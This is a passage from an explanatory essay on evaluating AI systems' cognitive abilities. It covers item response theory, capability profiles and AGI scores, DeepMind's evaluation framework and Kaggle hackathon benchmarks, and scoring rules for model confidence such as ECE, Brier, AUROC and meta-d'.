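Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If ability equals difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. If ability is one unit above difficulty, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit below, 27%.

The formula lets evaluators compare people who answered different questions, which is useful when a battery has too many for one person to answer. Suppose Ana answers 20 easy questions (b = −1) and gets 16 right, while Ben answers 20 hard ones (b = 1) and gets 10 right. Ana has the higher accuracy, 80% to 50%. But Ben's 50% means that his ability equals the difficulty of his questions, so his θ is 1. Ana's 80% puts her about 1.39 above the difficulty of hers, so her θ is about 0.39, lower than Ben's. When people answer the same questions, the Rasch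 model ranks them in the same order as their number of correct answers.

The Rasch model also assumes that all questions have the same discrimination, meaning they separate strong from weak test-takers equally well. This makes it the simplest model of its kind, as Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* explains. A two-parameter model adds a discrimination value a for each question, so that P = σ(a(θ − b)). If one test-taker is a unit above a question's difficulty and another is a unit below it, their chances of a correct answer are 88% and 12% when a = 2, but 62% and 38% when a = 0.5. A correct answer is therefore much weaker evidence of who is stronger when a is low.

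Researchers already use S-shaped curves to compare AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index of general capability. For each benchmark, it fits a curve that shows the score to expect from a model at any level of the index. A steep curve means models will soon reach the top of that benchmark.

However, evaluators need answers from many test-takers to estimate a question's difficulty. *Joint Estimation of Abilities* warns that estimates from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than estimates from large samples of people. DeepMind's second stage would supply plenty of human answers, but the Rasch model gives each question one difficulty for all test-takers, and Burnell and colleagues note that some tasks are easy for people and hard for AI. If a system fails questions that most people answer correctly and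 solves questions that few can, a single θ on the human scale does not describe it well. Evaluators would have to check whether its right and wrong answers follow the human order of difficulty before they trust its percentile.

### Building a profile from existing benchmarks

A question often requires several abilities at once, but the basic formula has only one ability parameter, θ. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) estimate several abilities together. They started with 18 abilities and about 19,500 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, rated how much of each ability every question requires, from 0 to 5. A statistical model then inferred the abilities of six AI systems from which questions they got right.

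For each ability that a question requires, the model computes a margin, which is the system's ability minus the question's demand, and then combines the margins into a chance of success. Suppose a question needs reasoning and memory, and a system's margins are +3 and −1. If strengths make up for weaknesses, the average margin of +1 gives a 73% chance of success (leaving out a constant in the model). If the weakest ability decides, the margin of −1 gives a 27% chance. Prunty and colleagues use a formula with an adjustable setting that can produce either result or anything in between. They give driving as an example where the weakest ability decides, since excellent spatial reasoning doesn't help a person who never learned the movements.

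The study also shows how much a profile can leave out. The two raters didn't agree on which questions demand attention and inhibitory control, or prospective memory (remembering to do something later). Their ratings of these two had a rank correlation of at most 0.09, compared with 0.38 to 0.81 for the others, so Prunty and colleagues dropped both abilities. They then merged the remaining 16 into eight, because many nearly always occurred in the same questions. None of the eight is metacognition. No question reached the highest level of demand on any of the eight, so the battery may not show the full ability of a strong system. The researchers have not yet profiled any people, so the results are levels on a scale, not percentiles.

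### How uncertain a profile is

Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to publish the uncertainty of every estimate, and they name three main sources of it. The first is task quality, since a badly worded prompt or a narrow set of tasks can change the results dramatically. The second is construct validity, which suffers when a task doesn't isolate the faculty it is meant to test or has leaked into training data. The third is randomness in the system's output, which can lead to very different results when the system repeats the same complex task.

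Evaluators can reduce the effect of randomness by repeating a test, but this doesn't make the test more valid. If it measures the wrong ability, running it 100 times gives a more precise estimate of that ability. Published error bars usually describe the uncertainty that more data would reduce, so a narrow range doesn't prove that the test is valid.

Many evaluators don't publish the uncertainty in their ability estimates. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) reports that a recent neural-network version of item response theory, and the methods its developers compared it with, produced only a single best estimate of each model's ability. The paper adds a way to calculate the uncertainty without retraining. Uncertainty matters when scores are close. In Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.48 (range 159.33 to 165.76) and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.71 (range 158.95 to 164.88). The ranges largely overlap,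 so the index does not show which model is more capable.

### The AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues also publish a profile, but they combine the domain scores into a single AGI Score. They divide the 10 points for each domain among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and theory of mind 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each. GPT-5 got 2 of the 4 points for induction, none for adaptation and full marks for the rest, for a total of 7.

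| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total score can hide large gaps in a system's abilities. GPT-5 scores 57% although it cannot store any new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. The rise from 27% for the 2023 version of GPT-4 to 57% for GPT-5 also combines different kinds of progress. Ten of the 30 points came from vision and hearing, which that version of GPT-4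 did not have at all, and another seven came from reasoning.

The 57% is the share of a checklist that GPT-5 completed, so it isn't a percentile either. Full marks require mastery of every domain, which Hendrycks and his co-authors say is more than a college degree implies. Without a human sample that has taken the same tests, nobody can tell what share of adults would score above 57%. Burnell and colleagues say that earlier benchmarks in general, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. Grading also involves some judgment. The tests are task descriptions with examples, which anyone can grade by hand, and Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that different people will arrive at different totals.

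*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* tries to fix the total score by using a different kind of average. It raises each domain score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more, and p = 0 is defined as the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. Averaging the results over all p from −1 to 1 lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (the paper's figure for the published 57%) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

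The idea is reasonable, but the 24% is less reliable than it looks. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5's should be zero because it scores zero on long-term storage. The paper gives 16% because it replaces zeros with a floor of 10⁻⁶ to avoid this. With a floor of 1%, the result is about 39%. The final 24% averages over such values, so it also depends on a floor chosen for convenience. To support the 24%, the paper notes that GPT-5 Pro scored about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but percentages on unrelated scales can be close by coincidence.

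In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores for only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* covers four other models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but it applies its formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks rather than the ten domains. So the 57% figure dates from 2025 and can't show how far models such as Claude Fable 5 have closed the gaps in memory and vision.

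### Which people, and which tools

In a sample of all adults with a high-school education, a model that solves university mathematics problems will be close to the top, because most of the sample cannot solve any. Compared with skilled mathematicians, as on DeepMind's earlier Levels of AGI scale, the same model might be average. The broad sample is useful for judging whether a system has the abilities of people in general, but of little use for judging whether it can replace a specialist. The sample also needs more definition, since the protocol doesn't name a country or a language. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral.

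Whether to allow tools is a harder choice. Psychologists usually restrict tools in tests of people to control the conditions and measure a particular mental process, but AI products come with search engines, calculators and other software. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the product as a whole because companies often don't disclose how the parts work, the parts may not be separable, and a test of the bare model wouldn't show how the product behaves in use. They add that the human brain also consists of interacting modules.

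They concede that the same model will seem more intelligent in one product than in another, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Giving people in the baseline the same tools keeps the comparison fair, but a memory test with internet access still only compares how well people and models search.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer to remove such aids. In their view, a search engine hides both a model's unreliable recall of facts from its training and its lack of a memory that it can update with its own experience. Both positions are defensible, because a company choosing a product needs results for the whole system, while a researcher trying to find out what a model lacks needs results without tools. Evaluators could run both versions and publish two profiles.

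For metacognition, the choice between testing the whole system and testing the model alone could decide the result. A developer might add a program that asks the model each question five times and flags the answer when the attempts disagree. The whole system would then get credit for monitoring its own answers, but the model alone might not.

### A developer who scored his own product

Any developer can describe a product in the terms of DeepMind's public framework. Sharma (2026) does this in *Gubernaut* for a software layer he built to keep language models' replies calm when users insult, flatter or manipulate them. A small language model rates each message's emotional intensity I from 0 to 1 and its tone v from −1 (hostile) to +1. Ordinary code computes a provocation value, P = I × max(0, −v), so that only hostile messages count. The code adds a multiple of P to a running total called arousal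 and subtracts a fixed amount every turn. When arousal is high, the code instructs the main model to respond to the evidence and not mirror the hostility, and it makes the model's output less random.

Sharma tested four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.3) with and without this layer, and had the same four rate how reactive the replies were. The replies were rated calmer with the layer in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and judge, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. The effect was large for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was easily provoked, and small for GPT-5.5, which was already calm.

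He then rated the layer's contribution to each of DeepMind's ten faculties. For metacognition he wrote "MEASURED" and cited the 15 combinations. But a calm reply to an insult is not evidence that a system knows whether its answers are right, and Sharma says that the layer monitors emotion and repetition, not the truth or quality of what the model writes. He also cites the same 15 combinations as evidence of better social cognition, and the same experiments for a "MEASURED" rating on executive functions, so he uses one set of calmness ratings to support claims about three faculties.

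His own records suggest that the calmness does not depend on monitoring. In a practice run on other models, a fault kept the tone ratings from reaching the code, so the layer never reacted to hostility, but the results still met his criteria. He attributes this to the layer's other features, such as its calm default instructions and less random output. He has not yet tested a model given only a fixed instruction to stay calm. His other evidence for metacognition is that arousal fell on all four models once the hostility stopped. But the code subtracts a fixed amount from arousal every turn, so it would have to fall on any model then.

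Sharma is open about much of this. He fixed his criteria before each run, published his failures, and states that he has met neither the human-baseline stage nor the profile stage of DeepMind's protocol. He claims, however, to meet its requirement of independent verification more strongly than usual, because he published the models' replies and anyone can rate them again. Rating them again would catch biased ratings but not a test of the wrong ability, and he withheld the questions and rating instructions, citing DeepMind's advice to keep test items private. DeepMind's protocol avoids this conflict between privacy and verification by having a third party audit the tasks as well as the results. An auditor with access to his questions could have challenged the use of a composure test to measure metacognition.

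## Finding the gaps in existing benchmarks

Sharma filled the metacognition row of DeepMind's framework with a test of composure. Anyone who checked only whether the row had a test would have counted metacognition as covered. To find gaps, evaluators have to look at what each test requires a system to do.

### How to look for a gap

An evaluator can start with a grid that lists the taxonomy's narrow abilities down the side and existing benchmarks across the top. She then reads each benchmark's questions and marks the abilities a system needs to answer them. Narrow abilities work better here than whole faculties because a benchmark may test only part of a faculty. A set of factual questions, for example, tests only the recall of facts. On a grid with one row for each of the ten faculties, it would make memory look covered even if nobody had tested whether a system can remember to do something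 later.

An empty row is the plainest gap, but a row with marks in it may still lack a usable test.

| Gap | What the evaluator finds | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| No test | no benchmark requires the ability | a new task |
| Possible contamination | the questions and answers are online | private questions, or new ones for each test |
| No isolation | a system can fail for reasons unrelated to the ability | pairs of tasks that differ only in that ability |
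| No human baseline | a system scores 58%, and nobody knows what people score | the same tasks given to a representative sample of people |

Humanity's Last Exam, which Burnell and colleagues cite as a useful benchmark for problem solving, has more than one of these problems. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Text Only (Preview)*, it consists of 2,700 very hard, public academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. To check for contamination, its makers also keep a private set and periodically compare results on the two. Suppose a model gets 45% of the public questions right but only 35% of 500 private ones. The standard error of that difference is about 2.3 points, so a 10-point gap would rarely arise by chance. If the two sets are equally hard, the model has probably seen some of the public questions or trained on very similar ones.

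The private set doesn't help isolate a single faculty. Scale AI describes the exam as a test of both deep reasoning and broad knowledge, so a model may fail a chemistry question because it reasons badly or because it never learned the chemistry. Although the exam is classified under problem solving, it also provides evidence about metacognition. When it came out, Scale AI reported that models were systematically overconfident in their answers. An evaluator who sorted benchmarks by their official purpose would miss this finding.

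### What DeepMind's claim rests on

Burnell and colleagues write that many useful benchmarks already exist for some parts of cognition, such as problem solving, perception and world knowledge. They see "large coverage gaps" in areas such as metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They conclude that existing benchmarks are not good enough to evaluate AI systems reliably, partly because of these gaps and partly because of the risk of contamination.

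They give four citations for the well-covered areas, two of them for world knowledge, and none for the gaps. Nobody can cite a missing test, but they also don't say how many benchmarks they looked at, how they sorted them or how many they found for each faculty. The claim is therefore a judgment by people who know the field well, and other researchers cannot check it by repeating a count.

The two lists also leave some faculties out. World knowledge is only one part of memory in DeepMind's taxonomy, and neither list mentions generation, reasoning or executive functions. In the public announcement, Burnell and Kelly add executive functions to the other four and call these the five abilities "where the evaluation gap is the largest". They publish no comparison of the gaps to support "largest", and they don't explain why they added executive functions.

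The judgment about metacognition is still plausible. Burnell's 2023 factor analysis included no metacognition tasks, which also supports it, though that is a very rough count and the tasks are now old. The evidence on attention is harder to interpret because the two AI raters in the study by Prunty and colleagues hardly agreed on which questions require it, so we can't say with much confidence whether the attention row is empty.

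### Rating the questions

A proper count needs a rule for deciding which abilities a question demands. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) propose one in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation*. They wrote 18 rubrics, each for rating how much of one thing a question demands, from level 0 (none) to level 5 and above. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate about 16,000 questions from 20 benchmarks. Three of the rubrics cover metacognition: picking out the relevant information, thinking critically about one's own reasoning, and telling what one knows from what one doesn't.

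These ratings describe a benchmark's contents, whatever its name. For example, Zhou and colleagues found that a set of civil service exam questions meant to test logical reasoning also requires knowledge and metacognition. This seems to contradict DeepMind, because it means ordinary benchmarks already contain questions that require metacognition.

A question can require metacognition without measuring it. Zhou and colleagues estimate a model's ability on each scale as the level of demand at which it answers correctly half the time. A model can therefore get a high score for telling what it knows from what it doesn't without ever stating its confidence or having the chance to decline to answer.

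How much such a score means depends on the question. If a puzzle leaves out a necessary fact and the right answer is "cannot be determined", a correct answer is fair evidence that the model noticed what was missing. A long physics problem may also get a high rating, because the solver should check each step. But a model that fails it may have neglected to check its work or may not know the physics, and the wrong answer doesn't show which. The grid's metacognition row has marks in it, but many of them belong to tests that don't isolate the faculty, so DeepMind's claim of a gap still holds in a weaker form.

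Tests may be weak even for the faculties that DeepMind considers well covered. In *Measuring What Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Their 29 expert reviewers found recurring faults in how designers define what they are measuring, choose tasks and score answers. Only 16% of the benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In 27%, the designers chose material for convenience, for example by reusing an existing exam.

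Bean and colleagues illustrate this problem with the AIME. Students take that exam without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model that does well on it may do worse when the numbers are awkward. Their review covers how benchmarks are made and doesn't sort them by faculty, so it can't show whether metacognition has worse tests than perception. But it does give a reason to doubt that a marked row means the faculty is covered.

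### The Kaggle hackathon

DeepMind tried to fill the gaps by offering prizes. On March 17, 2026, Burnell and Kelly announced a hackathon on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, with a track for each of the five faculties they had listed. Entrants had until April 16 to build a benchmark on Kaggle's Community Benchmarks platform and run it on a set of leading models. The $200,000 in prizes consisted of $10,000 for each of the two best entries in each track and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. The announcement mentions testing the entries on models but not on people, although collecting human baselines is the second stage of DeepMind's protocol.

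The results came out on June 1. Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026) announced that two of the company's researchers had won one of the four top prizes for GAUGE, which tests whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, users of the forum Hacker News complained that another top-prize entry was obviously the work of an AI. The article, which uses the story to recommend software with built-in controls, doesn't name the entry or offer evidence beyond the complaints, so the accusation is unconfirmed.

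#### Turn Bench

*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of the two designers of Turn Bench, describes how they made the benchmark, which won a prize in the executive functions track. The designer was at first more interested in metacognition, but distrusted the obvious method of asking a model how sure it is. The number it gives might be a by-product of training that means nothing to the model, and even if the number were accurate, the model might ignore it when deciding what to do.

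The designer's alternative was a bet in which, for example, a right answer wins $1, a wrong one loses $3, and declining to answer wins or loses nothing. A model whose chance of being right is p can expect to make p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 dollars by answering, which is positive only if p is above 0.75. A model that answers therefore reveals a confidence of more than 75%. The designer points out that this works only if the model is rational, doesn't mind risk and wants as much money as possible. The bet replaces one uncertain assumption, that the stated number means something, with others. The pair did submit an entry on metacognition, but the designer got stuck on the subject, and the entry on executive functions won instead.

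Turn Bench consists of two sets of simple games. In the Farm Games, the player either collects resources every turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them. The goal changes halfway through. In one game, a Claude Haiku model had spent five days on a farm that could no longer be finished in time. It called this a critical mistake, then wrote "I must finish what I started" and went on building.

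In DeepMind's terms, the model monitored itself correctly but failed at control. Turn Bench records this as a failure of executive functions. Both descriptions fit because metacognition and executive functions overlap here, so counting benchmarks by track would miss some of the evidence about metacognition.

In the Battle Games, two teams of three creatures fight, and the player must learn by trial and error which creature beats which. Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn but kept trying its other creatures, relearning what it already knew. It settled on a strategy around turn 13, just as the rules reversed, and then kept making bad exchanges.

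The games took a lot of computing to run. In one evaluation, a model plays 800 games (8 variants with 100 scenarios each). Some games last more than 20 turns, and the leading models tend to write paragraphs of reasoning every turn. As far as the designer could tell, Kaggle's software also couldn't store text that a model had already processed, so the model had to reread the whole game each turn. If every turn adds the same amount of text, a model reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 turns' worth of text in a 20-turn game, although only 20 turns' worth is new. Kaggle eventually gave the pair a larger computing budget.

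The designer also saved money by ending games early. The program stops a game when the model can no longer win. In the Farm Games, it awards a win as soon as the model switches to the right strategy, because models that switched nearly always went on to win. This sensibly focuses the test on the decision that matters, but the score no longer covers whether the model can carry out its new plan, which is also part of executive functions.

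Five people tried the games and found them trivial, which suggests that confusing rules did not cause the models' failures. But this is far from the baseline that DeepMind wants. Even if all five had won every game, the share of adults who could do so might be as low as about 55%, at a 95% confidence level. The five were also acquaintances of a designer, not a random sample of adults.

Turn Bench's designer has other doubts about the test. A model's score depends on how well the prompt brings out its ability, so no single prompt measures ability alone, and a better report would cover many prompts. The designer also thinks a good test should either closely resemble the real task or give stable results when the wording and setting change, and says Turn Bench does neither. Psychologists have spent decades linking test scores to how people do at work, but there is little such research on language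 models.

#### Shift schedules and self-correction

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* describes another entry in the executive functions track, which tests planning with work schedules. A model assigns employees to shifts, and a program compares its schedule with the best possible one, which ordinary optimization software can calculate. The model therefore gets a score from 0 to 100 instead of a pass or fail. The program also generates the problems, so the designer can make new ones whenever the old ones might have leaked. This deals with contamination without keeping the questions secret.

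The problems range from 105 to 3,360 shift slots, and the average score across all models falls from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones.

| Model | Small | Medium | Large | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 | 71.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 | 63.1 |

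Claude Opus 4.6 has the lowest average of the four but comes second on the large problems, so the ranking depends on problem size. The designer's claim that the benchmark isolates planning from general reasoning is doubtful for the large schedules, because a model has to track thousands of slots and write them all out. It may lose points because of working memory or the length of its output even if its plan is good. A human baseline would also be hard to collect, because few people would fill in 3,360 slots by hand.

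*Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition track, tested seven models on 100 items in three separate runs. Other language models judged the answers, and none judged a model from its own company. Overall scores ranged from 0.30 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.58 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Two of its results concern abilities that a metacognition test should measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed complete certainty on 27% of the items and was right on only 57.9% of those. When given a second chance to reflect on their answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 corrected 42% of its mistakes and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 12%. The second comparison is not entirely fair, because each model was correcting its own mistakes, and a model that makes few may be left with the hardest ones.

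The main conclusions are weaker. The summary of results concludes that all the models have a basic deficit in metacognition because none scored above 0.6. But there are no human scores for comparison, and people might do no better on the same items. The summary also claims that three sub-scores, which have Sanskrit names, rank in the same order for every model, and that this may be due to how language models generate text. But according to a note under the results, the sub-scores are approximations based on the overall scores and on "ordinal patterns", meaning the order in which they ranked. If that order was used to make the estimates, the estimates can't be evidence for it. The highest sub-score is also just the overall score plus 0.06 to 0.08 for all seven models, so it adds almost no information.

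Individuals or pairs had a month to make these entries, so it would be unfair to expect finished tests. The entries do suggest which gaps a contest can close. A good designer can invent a task in a few weeks and write a program to generate fresh items, but collecting scores from a large representative sample of adults takes an organization with money.

### Humanity's First Exam

DeepMind has that money. Burnell and colleagues wrote in March that they were already working with academics on held-out tests. As of late November 2026, however, DeepMind does not appear to have released such tests or human baselines for the ten faculties, and its new public benchmark that month measures something else.

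Oran Kelly, who had co-written the March announcement, introduced the benchmark on November 24. Kelly (2026) writes in *Humanity's First Exam* that it tests the reliability of language models with 544 prompts. LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) describes them as elementary text and image prompts covering 20 basic abilities. In one example, a model looks at a sign and lists the colors of certain letters in a given order. The benchmark checks whether a model succeeds repeatedly, including when the task changes slightly.

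Testing a model once on each question doesn't show how consistent it is. Suppose one model always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and always fails the rest, while another has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly. Both will score about 90% on one attempt. If a question counts only when five attempts in a row succeed, the first model still scores 90%, but the second scores 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A user can learn which tasks not to give the first model, but the second may fail at any task.

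Burnell and colleagues treat this randomness as a source of uncertainty, whereas Humanity's First Exam measures it. The exam also follows their advice to include tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. But if nearly every adult can answer the questions, almost everyone in a human baseline will score at the top, so the benchmark can show that a system falls short of people but not how far it exceeds them.

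The benchmark also relies on the public for new questions. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that a three-week hackathon offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong. New questions give some protection against contamination, but they are not strictly held out, since at least the person who submits each one knows it. LSDI points out that the benchmark comes from DeepMind and is not an independent evaluation, so it also falls short of the outside audit in DeepMind's own protocol.

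The exam does not fill the gap in tests of metacognition. A model that gives the right answer ten times out of ten is reliable, but this result does not show whether it can judge its own reliability. If another model is right six times out of ten, the benchmark can show this to users, but a test of metacognition would check whether the model itself could have warned them.

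## How confidence is scored

To find out whether a model could have warned users about its mistakes, an evaluator needs a confidence level for each answer and a rule for scoring those levels against whether the answers were correct. Researchers use several scoring rules, and different rules can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A reports 70% confidence every time. Model B reports 95% confidence on 60 answers, all correct, and 65% on the other 40, of which only 10 are correct. Model B's results look like those of a test-taker who knows 60 answers, guesses on 40 four-option questions, and greatly overrates the guesses.

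### Calibration error and the Brier score

The most common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Evaluators sort the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

N is the total number of answers, n_b the number in bin b, acc_b their accuracy and conf_b their average confidence. Model A's answers all fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 70%, so its ECE is 0. Model B's ECE is 0.6 × |1.00 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.25 − 0.65| = 0.03 + 0.16 = 0.19, or 19 percentage points.

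ECE depends on how the answers are binned. If an evaluator used two bins, split at 50%, all of Model B's answers would fall in the upper one. Its average confidence is 83% and its accuracy 70%, so its ECE would drop to 13 points. Its underconfidence on the easy questions would cancel some of its overconfidence on the hard ones. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) shows that binning also changes ECE on real data. The ECE of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was 0.082 with ten bins and 0.102 with twenty. With ten bins that each held the same number of answers, it was 0.051.

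The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the result z, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) Σ (c_i − z_i)²

A perfect Brier score is 0, and a model that always gives 50% scores 0.25. Model A scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Model B scores 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.35² + 0.3 × 0.65², or about 0.14. Model B has the better Brier score but a much worse expected calibration error (ECE).

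For models that use only a few confidence levels, the Brier score equals a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, plus a penalty for miscalibration and minus a reward for separating right answers from wrong ones. Models A and B are both 70% accurate, so a(1 − a) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for each. Model A has no penalty and no reward, while Model B has a penalty of about 0.07 and a reward of about 0.14.

### Sensitivity

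To measure the separation alone, evaluators use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). They pick a confidence cutoff and work out what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers lie above it. Plotting the two shares against each other for every possible cutoff gives a curve, and the AUROC is the area under it. The area also equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

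AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ P(c_right = c_wrong)

A model whose confidence carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that always ranks right answers above wrong ones has an AUROC of 1. Model A gives every answer the same confidence, so every comparison is a tie and its AUROC is 0.5. Model B gives all 30 of its wrong answers a confidence of 65%. Of its 70 right answers, 60 have higher confidence and 10 have the same. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (60 + 5) / 70, or about 0.93.

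Because AUROC uses only the order of the confidence levels, changing the numbers without changing their order leaves it the same.

| Model | ECE (points) | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| B: 95% and 65% | 19 | 0.93 | 0.14 |
| B with 100% and 25% instead | 0 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| B with 95% and 90% instead | 29 | 0.93 | 0.25 |

The last two rows show why evaluators need to report calibration and sensitivity separately. Anyone with a record of Model B's past answers can fix its miscalibration by replacing 95% with 100% and 65% with 25%. Nobody can fix Model A that way, because replacing 70% with another number still gives every answer the same confidence. In the last row, Model B has a worse Brier score than Model A, even though it separates right from wrong answers as well as before.

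The two properties also matter to different users. Someone who can check 40 answers by hand should prefer Model B, because its 40 least confident answers include all its mistakes. Model A's confidence scores don't help that person choose which answers to check. But someone who trusts the stated confidence and accepts any answer above 50% will accept all 30 of Model B's mistakes, even though only a quarter of its low-confidence answers are right.

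### Why accuracy affects the scores

The comparison so far was simple because both models were right equally often. If their accuracy differs, ECE and the Brier score can favor the more accurate one even if both express confidence in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show this with models that give a constant confidence q and have an accuracy of a:

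ECE = |a − q|

Brier = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Two models that always give 90% confidence can score differently, even though neither model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If one is right 70% of the time, its ECE is 20 points and its Brier score is 0.25. If the other is right 85% of the time, its ECE is 5 points and its Brier score is 0.13. Higher accuracy can also worsen ECE. If Model A's accuracy rose to 90% while its confidence stayed at 70%, its Brier score would improve from 0.21 to 0.13, but its ECE would rise from 0 to 20 points.

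In real tests, models are mostly overconfident, so higher accuracy usually lowers expected calibration error (ECE). In 40 pairwise model comparisons, Yang and colleagues found that the more one model's accuracy exceeded the other's, the lower its ECE tended to be relative to the other's (a correlation of −0.67). They propose comparing models under matched conditions. One method keeps only the questions that both models get right or both get wrong. Another keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until its accuracy matches the other's. In a third, both models rate the same pool of answers. After these adjustments, the model that had looked better calibrated often looked worse.

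Matching can itself make a well-calibrated model look poorly calibrated. Suppose Model C always gives 85% and is right 85% of the time, so it is as well calibrated as Model A. To bring its accuracy down to 70%, the reweighting counts each right answer 0.82 times and each wrong answer twice, which gives Model C an ECE of 15 points. Suppose also that the two models are both right on 65 questions and both wrong on 10. Accuracy on those 75 questions is 87%, so Model C is off by 2 points and Model A by 17. The two methods disagree about which model is better, even though a user could rely on either model's stated confidence. Yang and colleagues advise reading the methods together and regard disagreement as a sign that the choice of matching matters. Publishing accuracy beside every calibration score and comparing models that are about equally accurate is safer still.

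AUROC depends on accuracy too, for a less obvious reason that comes from signal detection theory.

### Signal detection and meta-d'

Signal detection theory is a model of how people make uncertain decisions. In one experiment, people saw a grid of 49 letters, all X's and O's, and had to decide which letter was more common. The theory treats a person's impression of each grid as a number x on a line. On grids with more X's, x varies around +d'/2 with a standard deviation of 1, and on grids with more O's it varies around −d'/2. The person answers "X" if x is above a cutoff, which is 0 for someone without a bias toward either letter. So d' measures how well the person can tell the two kinds of grid apart:

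d' = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of X grids that the person calls X, and F is the share of O grids that the person calls X. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If H is 70% and F is 30%, d' is z(H) − z(F) = 0.52 − (−0.52) = 1.05.

A person can base confidence on the same impression. The answer is probably right if x is far from the cutoff and nearly a guess if x is close to it. Someone who used all of this information would have an AUROC of about 0.67 at 70% accuracy but about 0.86 at 90%, because on an easier task the wrong answers come almost entirely from impressions near the cutoff. AUROC therefore rises with accuracy even though the person judges their own answers as well as the impression allows in both cases.

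Psychologists Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a correction in 2012. They asked what d' an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that a person actually gave, and called the result meta-d'. It measures sensitivity in the same units as d', so dividing one by the other gives metacognitive efficiency, often called the M-ratio:

M-ratio = meta-d' / d'

Fleming and Lau's *How to measure metacognition* (2014) is a standard reference for this approach. If a person with a d' of 1.05 gives confidence ratings like those of an ideal observer with a d' of 0.84, the M-ratio is 0.84/1.05, or 0.8, and the person used less information for the ratings than for the answers. A ratio of 1 means the ratings are as informative as the theory predicts for someone with that accuracy.

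### Where the ratio fails

The correction works fairly well for people. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures using data from experiments in which people made two-choice judgments about what they saw. From the hardest to the easiest conditions, the average AUROC rose by 2.29 standard deviations and meta-d' by 2.47. The M-ratio, which divides meta-d' by d', fell by only 0.18, a slight overcorrection. Subtracting d' from meta-d' overcorrected more, with a fall of 0.58. Rahnev concluded that no measure was clearly better than the M-ratio overall and that it remains a good default.

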